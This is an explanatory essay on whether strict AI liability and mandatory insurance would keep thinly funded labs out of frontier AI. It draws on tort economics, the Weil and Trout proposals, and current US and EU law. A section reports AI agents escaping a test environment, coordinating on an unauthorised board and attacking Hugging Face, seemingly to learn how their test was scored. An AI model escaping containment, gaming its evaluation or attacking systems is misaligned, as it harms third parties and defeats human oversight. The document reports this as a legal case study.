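# Liability and Mandatory Insurance as Barriers to Entry in Frontier AI

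## How can a rule about paying for harm limit who builds frontier AI?

Liability is a legal duty to pay for harm. Liability insurance is a contract under which an insurer takes over some of that duty in return for a fee. Governments use both to control dangerous activities such as blasting, driving and hauling hazardous waste. Some scholars and legislators now want to apply strict versions of them to frontier developers, the companies that train AI models at or near the highest capability yet reached. There are few such companies. Ramakrishnan's *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* names OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI among the handful that dominate the field. A rule that makes developers pay for harm, or insure against it, can limit how many there are without setting a cap, because some companies can't afford the cost.

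### Fault, strict liability and damages

Paying for harm is governed by tort law, which covers civil wrongs other than breach of contract. For example, someone hurt in a car crash who sues the other driver is bringing a tort claim, as the law professor Gabriel Weil explains in AXRP's podcast interview *Suing Labs for AI Risk with Gabriel Weil*. Such a claim requires no new legislation. Hyperdimensional's newsletter essay *How Should AI Liability Work? (Part II)* describes tort liability as "an ambient legal phenomenon", present unless a statute removes it. Lawfare notes that frontier developers already owe a general duty of reasonable care to everyone their activities foreseeably put at risk.

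Under negligence law, a defendant pays only for harm that reasonable care would have prevented. In one well-known version of the test, the court multiplies the harm by the chance that a precaution would have averted it, and finds fault if the precaution would have cost less than that. In practice the inquiry is narrow. Weil, in *Your AI Breaks It?*, gives the example of a driver who hits someone with an SUV. The court will ask whether he was speeding, texting or drunk, but not whether he needed so large a vehicle or whether the trip was worth the danger to other people. Weil expects that courts likewise won't examine a company's decision to train and deploy a poorly understood model in the first place.

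Under strict liability, people must pay for the harm they cause even if they took reasonable care. In the standard example, a blasting contractor pays if flying rubble hits a passer-by, however well he did the work. American courts apply strict liability only to activities that are uncommon and that remain highly dangerous even when people take reasonable care. Shavell (2018) describes and criticises these two tests in *The Mistaken Restriction of Strict Liability to Uncommon Activities*. Driving is common, so drivers are liable only if they are negligent.

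Damages are the money a losing defendant owes. Compensatory damages cover the claimant's actual loss. Punitive damages are added to that, and under current American law a claimant must show malice or recklessness to get them. Economists also see punitive damages as a way to make up for the cases in which an injurer escapes liability. Suppose a firm dumps waste at night and victims trace it to the firm one time in four. Damages equal to the harm would then cost the firm, on average, a quarter of the harm it does. Multiplying each award by four makes the average payment equal the harm. Shavell (2005), in *Liability for Accidents*, a survey of the economic theory, gives the general formula, which is to divide the harm by the probability that the injurer has to pay. Weil's proposal for near-miss punitive damages would charge a developer that caused limited harm for the risk it took of causing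 far more. The reasoning is similar, because nobody could collect damages after a large enough catastrophe.

### The case for making the developer pay

An externality is a cost or benefit that falls on people outside a transaction. If a customer's use of an OpenAI product harms a third party, for example, the product's price does not reflect that person's loss. Liability makes the seller pay for the loss. It works best where the harm is concentrated enough for the victim to sue. Weil would prefer a tax for exhaust fumes, which do a little damage to many people.

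The survey by Shavell puts the argument in one expression. Let *x* be what someone spends on care, *p(x)* the probability of an accident given that spending, and *h* the harm. The cost to society is

*x + p(x)h*,

and the best level of care, *x\**, makes that sum as small as possible. Under strict liability the injurer pays both terms, so he has every reason to choose *x\**. Under negligence, if the court sets its standard at *x\**, he also chooses *x\**, because meeting the standard frees him from paying damages. But then he pays only *x\**. The remaining expected harm, *p(x\*)h*, stays with the victims.

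Some invented figures for a blasting contractor show how much that can matter. Protective mats cost him $2,000 a season and cut the chance of a $1 million accident from 3% to 1%. They save $20,000 in expected harm, so he should buy them, and either rule gives him reason to. Under negligence, he then pays only for the mats. Under strict liability, he also pays for any accident, which adds an expected $10,000 a season and brings his total to $12,000. If he earns $8,000 a season before these costs, he keeps working under negligence and stops under strict liability. Society gains when he stops, because his work cost $12,000 a season and yielded only $8,000.

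So strict liability can remove a firm that has done nothing wrong by the standards of negligence. Economists who favour the rule regard this as one of its merits. They also like its reach into precautions that courts can't easily judge. In his 2018 article Shavell describes a construction firm with an ageing crane. Under negligence the firm may keep it, knowing that a claimant would struggle to prove the need for a newer one, whereas under strict liability the firm pays for any accident and has reason to replace it. How far the two rules diverge in cost depends on *p(x\*)h*, the harm that remains after every sensible precaution. For most businesses that is small. Weil's case for strict liability in AI is that there it may be large, because nobody yet knows which precautions are good enough. (Negligence isn't free for a careful firm either. Courts make mistakes, and lawyers charge for correcting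 them.)

An English court said in 1880, in a case that Ramakrishnan quotes, that if the reward from a dangerous machine won't pay for its damage, the machine "ought to be suppressed". He is unconvinced that this suits AI, because a general-purpose technology is likely to bring large benefits to people who never pay its maker. A developer that bears all of the costs but collects only part of the benefits may withhold something society would be better off having. He thinks this has probably happened with vaccines. Shavell would keep strict liability and subsidise the benefits. Ramakrishnan replies that no agency could target such a subsidy precisely enough, since the decisions at stake include how freely a model answers a question about drug dosages. His position is the more practical one, at least until someone designs the subsidy. A firm's failure to cover its damage out of revenue is therefore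 evidence, though not proof, that its activity does society more harm than good.

### What a liability policy does

In car insurance, the driver pays a premium, and if she injures someone, the insurer pays the damages up to the policy limit. She is responsible for any damages above it. The policy also has exclusions, which are kinds of harm or conduct the insurer won't pay for. For instance, an insurer may refuse a claim if the policyholder was reckless. Even the largest policies have limits; Weil's understanding in the AXRP interview was that existing policies tend to stop at around $10 billion.

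The premium consists of the expected claims and a loading. For a 1% chance of a $1 million payout, the expected claims are $10,000. The loading is everything the insurer charges above that to pay for uncertainty, capital, administration and profit. An insurer with a million drivers on its books can predict next year's claims fairly well, so it needs only a modest capital buffer. Claims are much harder to predict for an insurer covering five companies, each with a small chance of an enormous claim. Trout (2026), in *Healthy Insurance Markets Will Be Critical for AI Governance*, points out that highly volatile losses force insurers to hold larger capital buffers. The cost of that extra capital raises the loading.

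Insurers also supervise the firms they cover. They may make a safety standard a condition of cover, audit the policyholder, or charge careful clients less. Insurance weakens a policyholder's incentive to take care, because the insurer will pay for the harm, unless the insurer can observe that care and adjust the premium to match. Trout, who works for a company in the AI insurance business, argues that even crude pricing has some value, since a premium based on company size and scale of deployment still rises as a firm increases its risky activity.

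### From the rule to the market

In the simplest economic model, liability does not keep out one firm more than another. Shavell's survey assumes that competing firms are identical, so strict liability adds the same expected harm to each firm's unit cost. The price rises by that amount, customers buy less, and the industry shrinks. A barrier to entry, meaning a cost or condition that falls harder on new firms than on established ones, appears once firms differ.

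Large and small developers differ first in what they own. An insurance mandate is a legal duty to hold a set amount of cover before carrying on an activity, and it usually lets a firm count its own assets towards that amount. A company with enough assets need not buy a policy, so it bears the risk itself and avoids the insurer's markup over expected losses. A company with little money has to buy nearly the whole amount at the insurer's price. Large companies can also set up a captive, an insurance company that they own. Trout expects the major AI companies to do this if insurers exclude catastrophic AI risk, with smaller competitors "left out in the cold", either exposed to the risk or paying exorbitant premiums.

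A lab must also pay the premium before the activity starts, but a young company earns revenue later, if at all. Investors see that bill in advance, so some labs would never start, and some existing ones would give up frontier work. Others would sell themselves to a richer company whose assets could satisfy the requirement.

Private lenders, as well as the state, can demand cover. Trout recounts that after insurers lost $32.5 billion in the attacks of September 11, 2001, many limited their terrorism cover or stopped selling it. Banks often required that cover before they would lend, so major construction projects and commercial aviation stopped, and the government had to step in to stabilise the market.

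Liability without a duty to insure can encourage entry instead of limiting it. *The Judgment Proof Problem* (Shavell, 1986) analyses "judgment proof" firms, whose assets are worth less than the harm they might cause. Damages beyond what such a firm can pay do not deter it.

A licensing agency limits entry openly. It examines an application and can refuse it, as the US Food and Drug Administration does with new drugs, and the applicant knows who refused. Weil treats this sort of approval as a backstop in case near misses turn out to be rare. A liability rule limits entry less visibly. An underwriter quotes a price, an investor decides not to fund the company, and no public record shows that the company failed to form. Liability appeals to Weil because the government doesn't need to know what makes a model safe, since the rule gives the developer a reason to find out. An insurance mandate falls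 between the two because the legislature openly sets a condition of entry, but private insurers largely decide which of the poorer firms can meet it.

### Two reasons a firm stays out

Whether society loses when a firm stays out of the market depends on why it stays out. *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance* (Shavell, 2005) distinguishes people who stay out because their activity would do society more harm than good from those whose activity would be beneficial on balance but who lack the assets to meet the requirement.

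His example is a 1% chance of causing $1 million of harm, which is an expected harm of $10,000. Suppose four blasting contractors each pose that risk, and the law requires each to hold either $1 million of insurance or $1 million of his own. The gains below are what each would make from a season's work after all costs except liability, including the cost of care.

| Gain from the work | Own assets | No duty to insure | Duty to insure, premium $10,000 | Duty to insure, premium $20,000 |
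|---|---|---|---|---|
| $4,000 | $100,000 | works | stops | stops |
| $15,000 | $8,000 | works | cannot pay | cannot pay |
| $15,000 | $100,000 | works | works | stops |
| $15,000 | $2 million | works | works, buys no policy | works, buys no policy |

The contractor who gains $4,000 ought to stop. He worked before only because he could lose no more than $100,000, which made his expected bill $1,000 instead of $10,000. The other three all do work worth $5,000 more than the harm it threatens, but under the duty to insure, whether they can keep working depends on their wealth. The man with $8,000 lacks the cash for the premium. A lender who could check the figures would advance it, so his exclusion depends on a failure in the credit market as well as on the rule. The man with $100,000 can pay a fair premium, but a loading of $10,000 on top of it drives him out. Part of a loading pays for real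 administration and capital, so a high premium is not automatically unfair. Still, the contractor with $2 million does the same work at the same risk without facing the loading.

Shavell assumes "actuarially fair" premiums, which equal expected claims with no loading. Even so, he finds that the best required amount of cover may well be less than the full harm. A plain minimum-asset rule is worth having only if the average gain from the activity is smaller than the expected harm when people take no care, and the best threshold is always below the full harm. This is because someone whose assets fall just short of the full harm already has almost the right incentives. Lowering the threshold slightly to admit him does almost no damage, and it also admits others whose work is worth having.

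That result depends on whether care changes the probability of an accident, as Shavell assumes, or the size of the harm. Kim and Koh, in *Minimum Asset and Liability Insurance Requirements on Judgment-Proof Individuals*, model the second case and find that a complete ban on judgment-proof parties could be the best policy. Safety work at an AI lab plausibly affects both, since testing a model may prevent an accident and restricting its release may limit the harm from one.

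The distinction is hard to apply to real labs because there is no agreed estimate of the harm a frontier model might cause, and much of its benefit goes to people outside the company. Similarly, the regulator in Shavell's model can see what each applicant owns, but not what he stands to gain or how careful he is. An asset threshold therefore excludes the contractor with $8,000 whether or not his season's work would do more good than harm.

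## What has been proposed, and what is the law now?

As of December 2026, no jurisdiction requires frontier developers to insure against the harm their models cause. Such a requirement exists only in proposals, most of them American, as does strict liability designed for frontier AI. Developers are mostly subject to ordinary negligence law, plus a few state statutes on transparency and, in the European Union, a new rule about defective products.

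### Who wants developers to pay, and for what

*Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (Weil, 2024) sets out the most detailed plan. Weil argues that most of the expected harm from advanced AI comes from catastrophes too large for anyone to compensate the victims. He therefore wants courts to treat training and deploying advanced AI as abnormally dangerous activities, like blasting, which would make developers strictly liable. He also wants courts to award punitive damages in near-miss cases without proof of malice or recklessness. The plan also needs legislation to require developers to carry liability insurance for training and deploying advanced systems, and to put part of any punitive damages into an AI safety fund.

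In *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance*, Weil (2024) proposes that the required insurance coverage rise as models gain potentially dangerous capabilities. A developer could deploy a system only if it could buy an affordable policy or raise enough capital from investors to self-insure.

The economist Robin Hanson suggested a related rule in 2023, which he called "foom liability". "Foom" is slang for an AI system improving itself so fast its owners lose control of it. Hanson thinks this is unlikely, but he offered the rule to people who fear it. Developers would be strictly liable for certain harms, and the damages would multiply with each warning sign that contributed to the harm, such as self-improvement, deception or theft. A court would count warning signs, whereas under Weil's plan it would have to estimate the chance of a catastrophe that never happened.

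Trout (2024), in *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses*, proposes strict liability for a much narrower class of events, "Critical AI Occurrences", which cause catastrophic losses or easily could have. A statute might identify them by the money lost, the type of technical failure, the kind of weapon involved or the infrastructure affected. The developer alone would be liable, up to a cap, and would have to carry insurance. Trout takes this arrangement from American nuclear law. One of his reasons for requiring insurance is a "winner's curse", in which the most successful developers are likely to be those who most underestimate the danger. A premium would give them the insurer's estimate of the danger before any harm occurs.

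Trout concedes that liability would create new barriers to entry. He gives this little weight because other scholars expect the industry to produce natural monopolies anyway (markets that one firm can serve more cheaply than several). In 2026, however, Ramakrishnan still named five leading developers.

The Future of Life Institute, a campaign group, has drafted a model bill that any legislature can copy. *Holding AI Companies Accountable for Catastrophic Harm* (2026) would make a frontier developer strictly liable if its model killed at least 100 people, seriously injured at least 500, caused $1 billion of property damage or significantly disrupted critical infrastructure. The bill covers general-purpose models that took more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations to train and are powerful enough to cause such harm. A company that releases a model's weights, the numbers that let anyone run a copy,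 would be liable for foreseeable catastrophes for five years. The bill would also void contracts that make a customer cover the developer's liability.

The bill defines a frontier developer by the model it trains, not by the company's size, so a startup that trained such a model would seem to be covered, although the institute describes startups as outside the bill's scope. The bill's key provisions include neither punitive damages nor a duty to insure. A poorly funded lab could therefore begin work without first showing that it could pay damages. Neither Weil's plan nor Trout's would allow this.

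### Insurers in place of auditors

By 2026 private auditing was the more popular idea among American lawmakers. Under this approach, the state licenses independent verification organisations, and developers hire one to check their safety work. Weil (2026) describes the idea's spread in *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees*. The FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan bill introduced in the House of Representatives in July 2026, would require the largest frontier developers to retain such auditors. Connecticut has enacted a pilot scheme with up to five verification organisations, whose certificates would help a company in court without fully protecting it. California's SB 813 would have shielded certified developers from tort claims, but it failed.

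Weil objects that an auditor who depends on developers for repeat business has a reason to be lenient. He compares such auditors to the credit-rating agencies before the 2008 financial crisis, which competed for fees from the companies whose securities they rated. He proposes replacing the auditor with an insurer, because an insurer that underestimates the risk has to pay the claims. He cites Underwriters Laboratories, which certifies the safety of electrical goods. It began in 1894 with the backing of fire insurers, who needed honest assessments of the fire risk from electricity because they paid when buildings burned.

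Under this plan, the government would set the minimum cover and check that insurers were solvent. Insurers, not the government, would judge which models were safe, using their own specialists or an outside firm. Policies would run for a year and cover the developer as a whole. A new frontier training run or a release of weights would trigger a new assessment. Weil limits the plan to harms that private capital can pay for. For larger harms, he says, an insurer has no more at stake than a paid auditor, so the law should make insurers disclose their risk assessments and hold them liable for false ones.

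Such a requirement would burden poorly funded labs more than an audit would, since they have to buy most of their cover. Weil replies that an industry able to raise tens of billions of dollars for computing can afford insurance. If a company must slow down or change direction because it cannot pay, he says, "that is the system working". He is right about the industry as a whole, but some firms may still be unable to pay. Weil also expects insurers to charge more when the risk is ambiguous, and calls the surcharge a tax on opacity. A new lab may therefore pay more than an equally careful older one because it has less of a safety record to show.

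### Strict liability or negligence?

Lawyers who consider frontier AI dangerous disagree about whether strict liability suits it. In *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance*, van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung (2024) give government safety rules priority over lawsuits. They accept that frontier development could count as abnormally dangerous, since few firms do it and the risks may prove unusually large. But judges hesitate to add to the list of such activities, and they tend not to apply strict liability to the maker of a dangerous object once it has left the maker's hands, as happens when a company publishes a model's weights.

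They also doubt that lawsuits of any kind can do enough. Someone whose bank login is stolen with the help of an AI system may never learn that AI was involved. Cases can take years, and because most end in settlement, courts get few chances to develop the law. Even a large company could not pay the full damages from a big enough catastrophe.

Weil answers that legislation can fix most of this. A statute could announce strict liability and punitive damages in advance, and developers, expecting to pay, would respond before any judgment. He also thinks courts would find strict liability easier to apply than negligence, because they would not have to decide what reasonable care means in a highly technical field. Under strict liability, a company also benefits from inventing better precautions, whereas under negligence it benefits only from adopting established ones.

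He responds to the worry about innovation by arguing that strict liability, properly applied, discourages a project only if its risks exceed its expected benefits. Ramakrishnan's point about vaccines applies here too.

In his 2026 article, Ramakrishnan adds a different objection, about misuse. He imagines a novice who learns programming from a model so well that he can hack into a cryptocurrency wallet and steal its contents. Under a general rule of strict liability, the developer would owe the victim the money because its model taught programming well. In another example, a university carelessly adapts a developer's model to diagnose rare diseases, and a patient gets the wrong diagnosis. Ramakrishnan doubts that any court would make the original developer pay. He also notes that a general-purpose model has so many possible misuses that its developer can hardly foresee them all, which makes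 the risk hard to insure. This could be the most expensive feature of a broad rule for a small lab.

His examples are strong arguments against strict liability for everything a model contributes to, but much weaker ones against the narrow proposals. The Future of Life Institute's bill could apply to the cryptocurrency theft only if at least $1 billion were stolen, and a single misdiagnosis is not a Critical AI Occurrence. A hard case remains when a terrorist uses a model to make a weapon even though the developer took every sensible precaution. Strict liability makes the developer pay, and the developer may respond by withholding help with legitimate biology. Whether that is a good outcome depends on how much the help is worth and how much easier it makes the attack, and neither side has estimated these.

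Ramakrishnan defends negligence law but proposes changes to it. He wants courts to recognise claims for purely financial loss, which negligence law now allows only in narrow circumstances. For example, a customer defrauded by a company's AI sales agent may have no claim, even if the company's careless work led to the fraud. He also proposes a "malfunction doctrine", which would let a victim take the case to a jury by showing that the model behaved in a clearly flawed way, without further evidence of carelessness. In a stronger version, the developer would then have to prove that it took care. These changes would raise every developer's legal costs, but they would burden a careful newcomer less than strict liability, because a lab that persuaded the jury it had taken care would still owe nothing for harm that occurred despite that care.

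Ramakrishnan warns that, under either rule, a developer that investigates its model's dangers creates evidence that a claimant could later use, so fear of lawsuits may discourage it from looking. He therefore wants the state, or neutral experts, to check how developers investigate risk. Weil would have an insurer do the checking and offer lower premiums to companies that are open about their systems.

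### The law in force

Negligence is the only kind of tort liability that clearly applies to AI developers in the United States today, according to Ramakrishnan. Product liability, which is strict in some respects, might also apply, but no state court has clearly resolved whether software is a product or a service. Even if models count as products, product liability wouldn't cover harm from a model that is used only internally or stolen. In California, Assembly Bill 316 prevents defendants from escaping liability by arguing that the AI acted autonomously, but the claimant still has to establish liability on some other ground.

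State laws for frontier developers deal mainly with disclosure. *New York RAISE Act* (The Paypers, 2026), an article in a trade publication, compares three of them. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents within 15 days. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on January 1, 2027, imposes similar duties on developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, with a 72-hour reporting deadline and fines of up to $1 million for a first violation. A similar Illinois law takes effect the same day and will add annual independent audits in 2028. None of the three creates strict liability, new punitive damages or a duty to insure. New York's revenue threshold exempts smaller companies, whereas an insurance mandate would burden them most because they would find the premium hardest to pay.

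California came closer to a liability law with SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in September 2024. The bill would have required developers to take reasonable care, but it did not impose strict liability or require them to carry insurance. The state's attorney general could have sued for damages, penalties of up to 10% of the cost of the computing power used in training, and punitive damages under California's ordinary test of malice, oppression or fraud. Courts could also have disregarded a corporate structure set up to avoid liability.

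The EU has gone further on strict liability, though only for defects. Its revised Product Liability Directive treats software, including AI systems, as a product, and applies to products placed on the market after December 9, 2026. A claimant must prove a defect, damage and a causal link between them, but not that the maker was careless. If the technology is so complex that proving the defect or the link would be excessively difficult, the court may presume it. Only individuals can claim, so if an AI agent damaged a company's servers, the company would have to sue under another law. The directive provides for compensation but not punitive damages, and it does not require companies to carry insurance.

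In October 2020, the European Parliament asked for strict liability and compulsory insurance for operators of high-risk AI systems, with compensation for death or injury capped at €2 million. The European Commission, which drafts EU laws, instead proposed a directive in 2022 that would have made fault-based claims easier, but withdrew it in 2025.

| Measure | Status, December 2026 | Strict liability | Punitive damages | Duty to insure |
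|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | in force | no | none added | no |
| New York RAISE Act | starts January 2027 | no | none added | no |
| Illinois SB 315 | starts January 2027 | no | none added | no |
| California SB 1047 | vetoed in 2024 | no | yes, with proof of malice, oppression or fraud | no |
| EU Product Liability Directive | applies from December 2026 | yes, for defects | no | no |
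| Future of Life Institute bill | model text | yes, for catastrophes | none listed | none listed |

### Bills in Congress and the White House's preference

The FRONTIER Act is mainly about audits. An earlier draft, the Great American AI Act, would have required large frontier developers to publish and follow plans for catastrophic risk, report incidents and submit to third-party audits. The Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan's *Frequently Asked Questions* (2026) lists civil penalties and court orders as the sanctions for violations. A developer would owe the penalties for breaching a safety duty, not merely because its model had caused harm. Weil wants Congress to amend the FRONTIER Act to connect the audits to insurance.

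On October 7, 2026, Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a discussion draft of the Clear Liability for Artificial Intelligence Misconduct (CLAIM) Act. According to Wu (2026), in *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*, the bill is meant to make it easier for third parties to sue AI developers. Either negligence or strict liability could serve that purpose, and making lawsuits easier would not by itself require anyone to buy insurance.

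Other members of Congress would go beyond negligence. The AI LEAD Act, a 2025 Senate bill, would subject AI developers to product liability claims, including defective design and failure to warn (Leake Andersson, *Product Liability Claims Against AI Developers*). The law firm Barnes & Thornburg describes a 2026 Senate draft that would expose developers to claims for negligence, strict liability and breach of warranty. That draft would also override state regulation of AI. In September, Senate negotiators were discussing another plan that would override state regulation, and that would combine a duty of care with a federal power to block releases (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*).

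Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Chris Murphy, a Democrat, have introduced a bill that would make developers and operators civilly and criminally liable for hacking by AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks on their own (Graham, *AI firms should be held liable for their models' actions, lawmakers say*, 2026). Hawley's call for new rules put him at odds with much of his party and the White House (Roll Call, *Senators debate liability for 'rogue' AI agents*, 2026). More AI bills are likely, because Democrats plan to introduce many when they take control of Congress (Claims Journal, *Democrats Planning Flood of AI Bills When They Take Control of Congress*, 2026).

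The Trump administration prefers existing liability law to new rules. *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue* (Eastland, 2026) reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and David Sacks, formerly the White House's lead adviser on AI, expect liability law to work better than new regulation. President Trump has also said the Justice Department should step in if models get out of control. On October 9 his AI task force warned companies to disclose incidents immediately and remedy the harm, but did not say what the penalty would be for failing to do so.

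Legal experts told Eastland that existing law may be too weak for this. Courts have few precedents on how careful a developer must be, or on how to divide responsibility between the developer and the customer who gave an agent its instructions. In March 2026 the White House recommended that Congress bar states from penalising AI developers for unlawful acts that other people commit with their models. A ban broad enough to cover tort claims would remove some of the liability that Bessent and Sacks want to rely on, though it would not protect a developer whose own agents did the damage.

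### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, Hugging Face, a company that runs a platform for sharing AI models, suffered a cyberattack. OpenAI reported on July 21 that its own agents had escaped from a supposedly isolated test environment and carried out the attack. According to a summary by the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026), an investigation by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, found that more than 1,200 agents had exchanged over 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board, and that about 700 of them took part in the attack. METR concluded that they seemed mainly to be trying to find out how the test was scored.

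California sued OpenAI on November 16, alleging that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards (*Los Angeles Times*, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI without safeguards*). Foreseeability and the quality of the safeguards are also the central questions in a negligence case.

California has a good argument on foreseeability. Two years earlier, van der Merwe and colleagues had described a hypothetical case in which a model being tested writes a computer worm that escapes the test environment, and suggested that the company could be liable for careless development. Assembly Bill 316 also prevents OpenAI from defending itself in California by saying that the agents acted autonomously.

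The type of harm may cause more difficulty, because negligence law often does not compensate purely financial loss, and a hacked company's losses can consist largely of staff time, investigation and lost business. Product liability also fits poorly, since these agents were being tested and OpenAI had not sold them to anyone. A private claimant in Hugging Face's position could therefore struggle even with strong evidence of carelessness, although a state has legal powers that a private claimant lacks.

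Weil is more concerned about the harm that could have happened but didn't. The break-in involved weakened safeguards and failed containment, and he points out that the worst scenarios would involve the same failures. Under his plan, though not under current law, a court could make OpenAI pay for that wider danger even if the company had been neither malicious nor reckless.

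## Why can liability without insurance favour thinly funded labs?

A court can order a company to pay $10 billion, but it can't collect more than the company owns. This limit affects the decisions a judgment-proof firm, one that can't pay for all the harm it might cause, makes long before any accident. In his 1986 article, Shavell gives the example of an electricity company with assets of $100 million that is considering building a nuclear plant. An accident there could do billions of dollars of harm, but the company can lose only its $100 million. It may therefore build a plant that isn't worth the danger, and then spend too little on making it safe.

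Suppose a firm has assets *A* and could cause harm *H*. With *x* again standing for spending on care and *p(x)* for the chance of an accident, the firm chooses *x* to minimise

*x + p(x) min(A, H)*,

where min(*A*, *H*) is the smaller of the two amounts. For a firm that could pay in full, that amount is *H*, and its costs match society's. If *A* is a tenth of *H*, preventing an accident saves the firm only a tenth of what it saves everyone together, so the firm stops spending on care too early. With few enough assets it spends nothing. Its expected bill is also smaller than the cost to society, so it takes on projects that do more harm than good.

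Some evidence suggests that firms with little left to lose take less care. Ohlrogge (2023), in *Down the Tubes*, followed about 350 American firms that released pollutants into public waters and later declared bankruptcy. As bankruptcy approached, the rate at which they polluted beyond their permitted limits rose by 50%. After they filed, it returned to its earlier level. This fits Shavell's prediction, but a failing firm is also short of cash, and that alone could lead it to spend less on pollution control. If so, the finding may not carry over to a young AI lab, which may own little compared with the harm it could do but still have plenty of investors' money to spend.

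### Two labs with the same project

A hypothetical example shows how the limit affects entry. Two labs are each considering the same project, which has a 2% chance of causing $10 billion of harm. Spending $50 million on safety would halve that chance. The project would earn either lab $120 million before safety spending and damages. Both labs are strictly liable, but one has $1 billion in assets and the other has $10 billion.

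In this example, liability alone keeps out the richer, more careful lab and lets in the poorer one. The richer lab would have to pay for all the harm. Spending $50 million on safety work would cut its expected damages from $200 million to $100 million, so it would do the work if it entered. Its total bill would then be $150 million, which is more than the $120 million the project earns, so it stays out. The poorer lab can lose only $1 billion, so it expects to pay $20 million in damages without the safety work and $10 million with it. It therefore skips the work, enters, and expects to make $100 million. Society's expected loss is $80 million, because the project earns $120 million and does $200 million of expected harm.

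Under these figures, the safety work pays for itself only if a lab has more than $5 billion in assets, and the lab gives up the project only if it has more than $7 billion. A lab with $6 billion would do the safety work and still enter, at a loss to society of $30 million.

Shavell shows that negligence law gives a judgment-proof firm a stronger reason to take care than strict liability does, because a careful firm escapes liability altogether. In the example, $50 million of safety work would free a lab from all its expected damages, so the work would be worthwhile for any lab with more than $2.5 billion. The lab with $1 billion would still skip it, while the richer lab would do the work, owe nothing further, and enter.

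The poorer lab's costs are $30 million lower than the richer lab's under negligence and $130 million lower under strict liability. The gap widens because switching to strict liability raises only the richer lab's costs. The Future of Life Institute's model bill would move the law toward strict liability.

Some economists have argued that a poor firm might take too much care. If an accident would bankrupt the firm anyway, a court can't take the money it has already spent on safety, which makes safety cheaper. For the lab with $1 billion, this discount is worth about $500,000 on $50 million of safety work, far too little to change its decision. Van ’t Veld, Rausser and Simon (1997), in *The Judgment Proof Opportunity*, add that sensible owners would pay out spare cash as dividends rather than leave it in the firm for a court to take, so every dollar spent on safety costs them a full dollar.

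Their paper also examines price competition between such firms. If doubling a firm's size doubles its output, costs and number of accidents, strict liability drives out all but the smallest firms. A large firm must charge enough to cover the harm it does, while a small one can charge less because it will go bankrupt instead of paying in full.

The result reverses if large firms are much better at preventing accidents. When doubling a firm's size at least halves its accident rate per unit of output, a large firm has no more accidents in total than a small one and can spread the cost of each over more sales. Van ’t Veld and colleagues looked for this pattern in American workplace injuries. In the primary metals industry, workers at plants with 50 to 99 employees had almost 20 times the injury rate of workers at plants with 2,500 or more. Even that was less than the roughly 25-fold difference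 needed, and they judged the evidence inconclusive.

Frontier AI doesn't fit the assumption that costs rise with output, since a model is expensive to train however few people use it. Trout (2025) argues in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* that much safety research is also a fixed cost that developers pay in advance. Both costs favour large firms, so liability alone is unlikely to let tiny firms dominate frontier AI. Instead, it would favour labs that can raise enough money to train a frontier model but, once they have spent it, own little that a court could seize.

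### Adding a duty to insure

The poorer lab would buy full insurance only if the law required it, because nine-tenths of the premium would cover damages that the lab could never have paid itself. A cautious firm might buy a policy voluntarily to protect its assets, but Shavell finds that below a certain level of assets even a cautious firm does better without one.

Suppose the law requires each lab to have $10 billion in assets or insurance, and the poorer lab insures the full amount. The insurer can see whether the lab does the safety work, and charges a fair premium of $200 million without the work and $100 million with it. The work costs $50 million and cuts the premium by $100 million, so the lab does it and bears a total cost of $150 million, the same as the richer lab. Both labs therefore reject a project that earns $120 million and accept one that earns $200 million.

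Now suppose the insurer's loading doubles the premium. The poorer lab bears $250 million and has to abandon the $200 million project. The richer lab self-insures, still bears $150 million, and goes ahead. If the poorer lab could count its own assets and insure only the remainder, its bill would be about $242 million, which is still more than $200 million.

| Rule | Bill for lab with $1 billion | Bill for lab with $10 billion | Who enters if the project earns $120 million | Who enters if it earns $200 million |
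|---|---|---|---|---|
| Negligence, no duty to insure | $20 million | $50 million | both | both |
| Strict liability, no duty to insure | $20 million | $150 million | poorer lab | both |
| Strict liability and insurance, fair premium | $150 million | $150 million | neither | both |
| Strict liability and insurance, doubled premium | $250 million | $150 million | neither | richer lab |
| Strict liability and insurance, fair premium, insurer can't observe care | $200 million | $150 million | neither | richer lab; poorer lab breaks even |

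How much loading a lab can bear depends on how much its project earns. If the project earns $200 million, any premium above one and a half times expected claims excludes the poorer lab. If it earned $1 billion, even the doubled premium would not exclude either lab. Whether mandatory insurance keeps labs out of frontier AI therefore depends on both actual premiums and how profitable the excluded work would have been.

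A legislature could also require less cover. Trout pointed out in 2024 that insolvency already caps what a developer pays, so a developer would pay more than it does now under compulsory insurance and a legal cap well above its expected assets. A cap of $6 billion would make the safety work worthwhile for the poorer lab. Even with a doubled premium, that lab's bill would be $170 million, and it could take on the $200 million project. The drawback is that a fair premium would reduce the bill to $110 million, so both labs would also enter when the project earned only $120 million.

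In the last row of the table, the insurer can't tell whether the lab does the safety work, so a fully insured lab has no reason to do it. The insurer expects this and charges $200 million. That is $50 million more than the richer lab's bill, even without any loading, and society also loses $50 million because the work isn't done. In Shavell's nuclear example, an insurer could check whether the company had installed a safety device more easily than how well it had trained its operators. AI insurers may face a similar difficulty, because it's easier to confirm that a lab ran a test than to know how honestly its staff looked for problems.

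### Requiring assets instead

A government could instead bar any firm whose own assets fall below a set amount, without accepting insurance as a substitute. In the example, a threshold of $7 billion would stop poorer labs from entering when the project earns only $120 million. It would also keep the lab with $1 billion out of a project that earns $300 million, although society would gain $100 million from that project even if the lab were careless. Requiring insurance would let the lab enter, even at the doubled premium, and make it careful, raising society's gain to $150 million.

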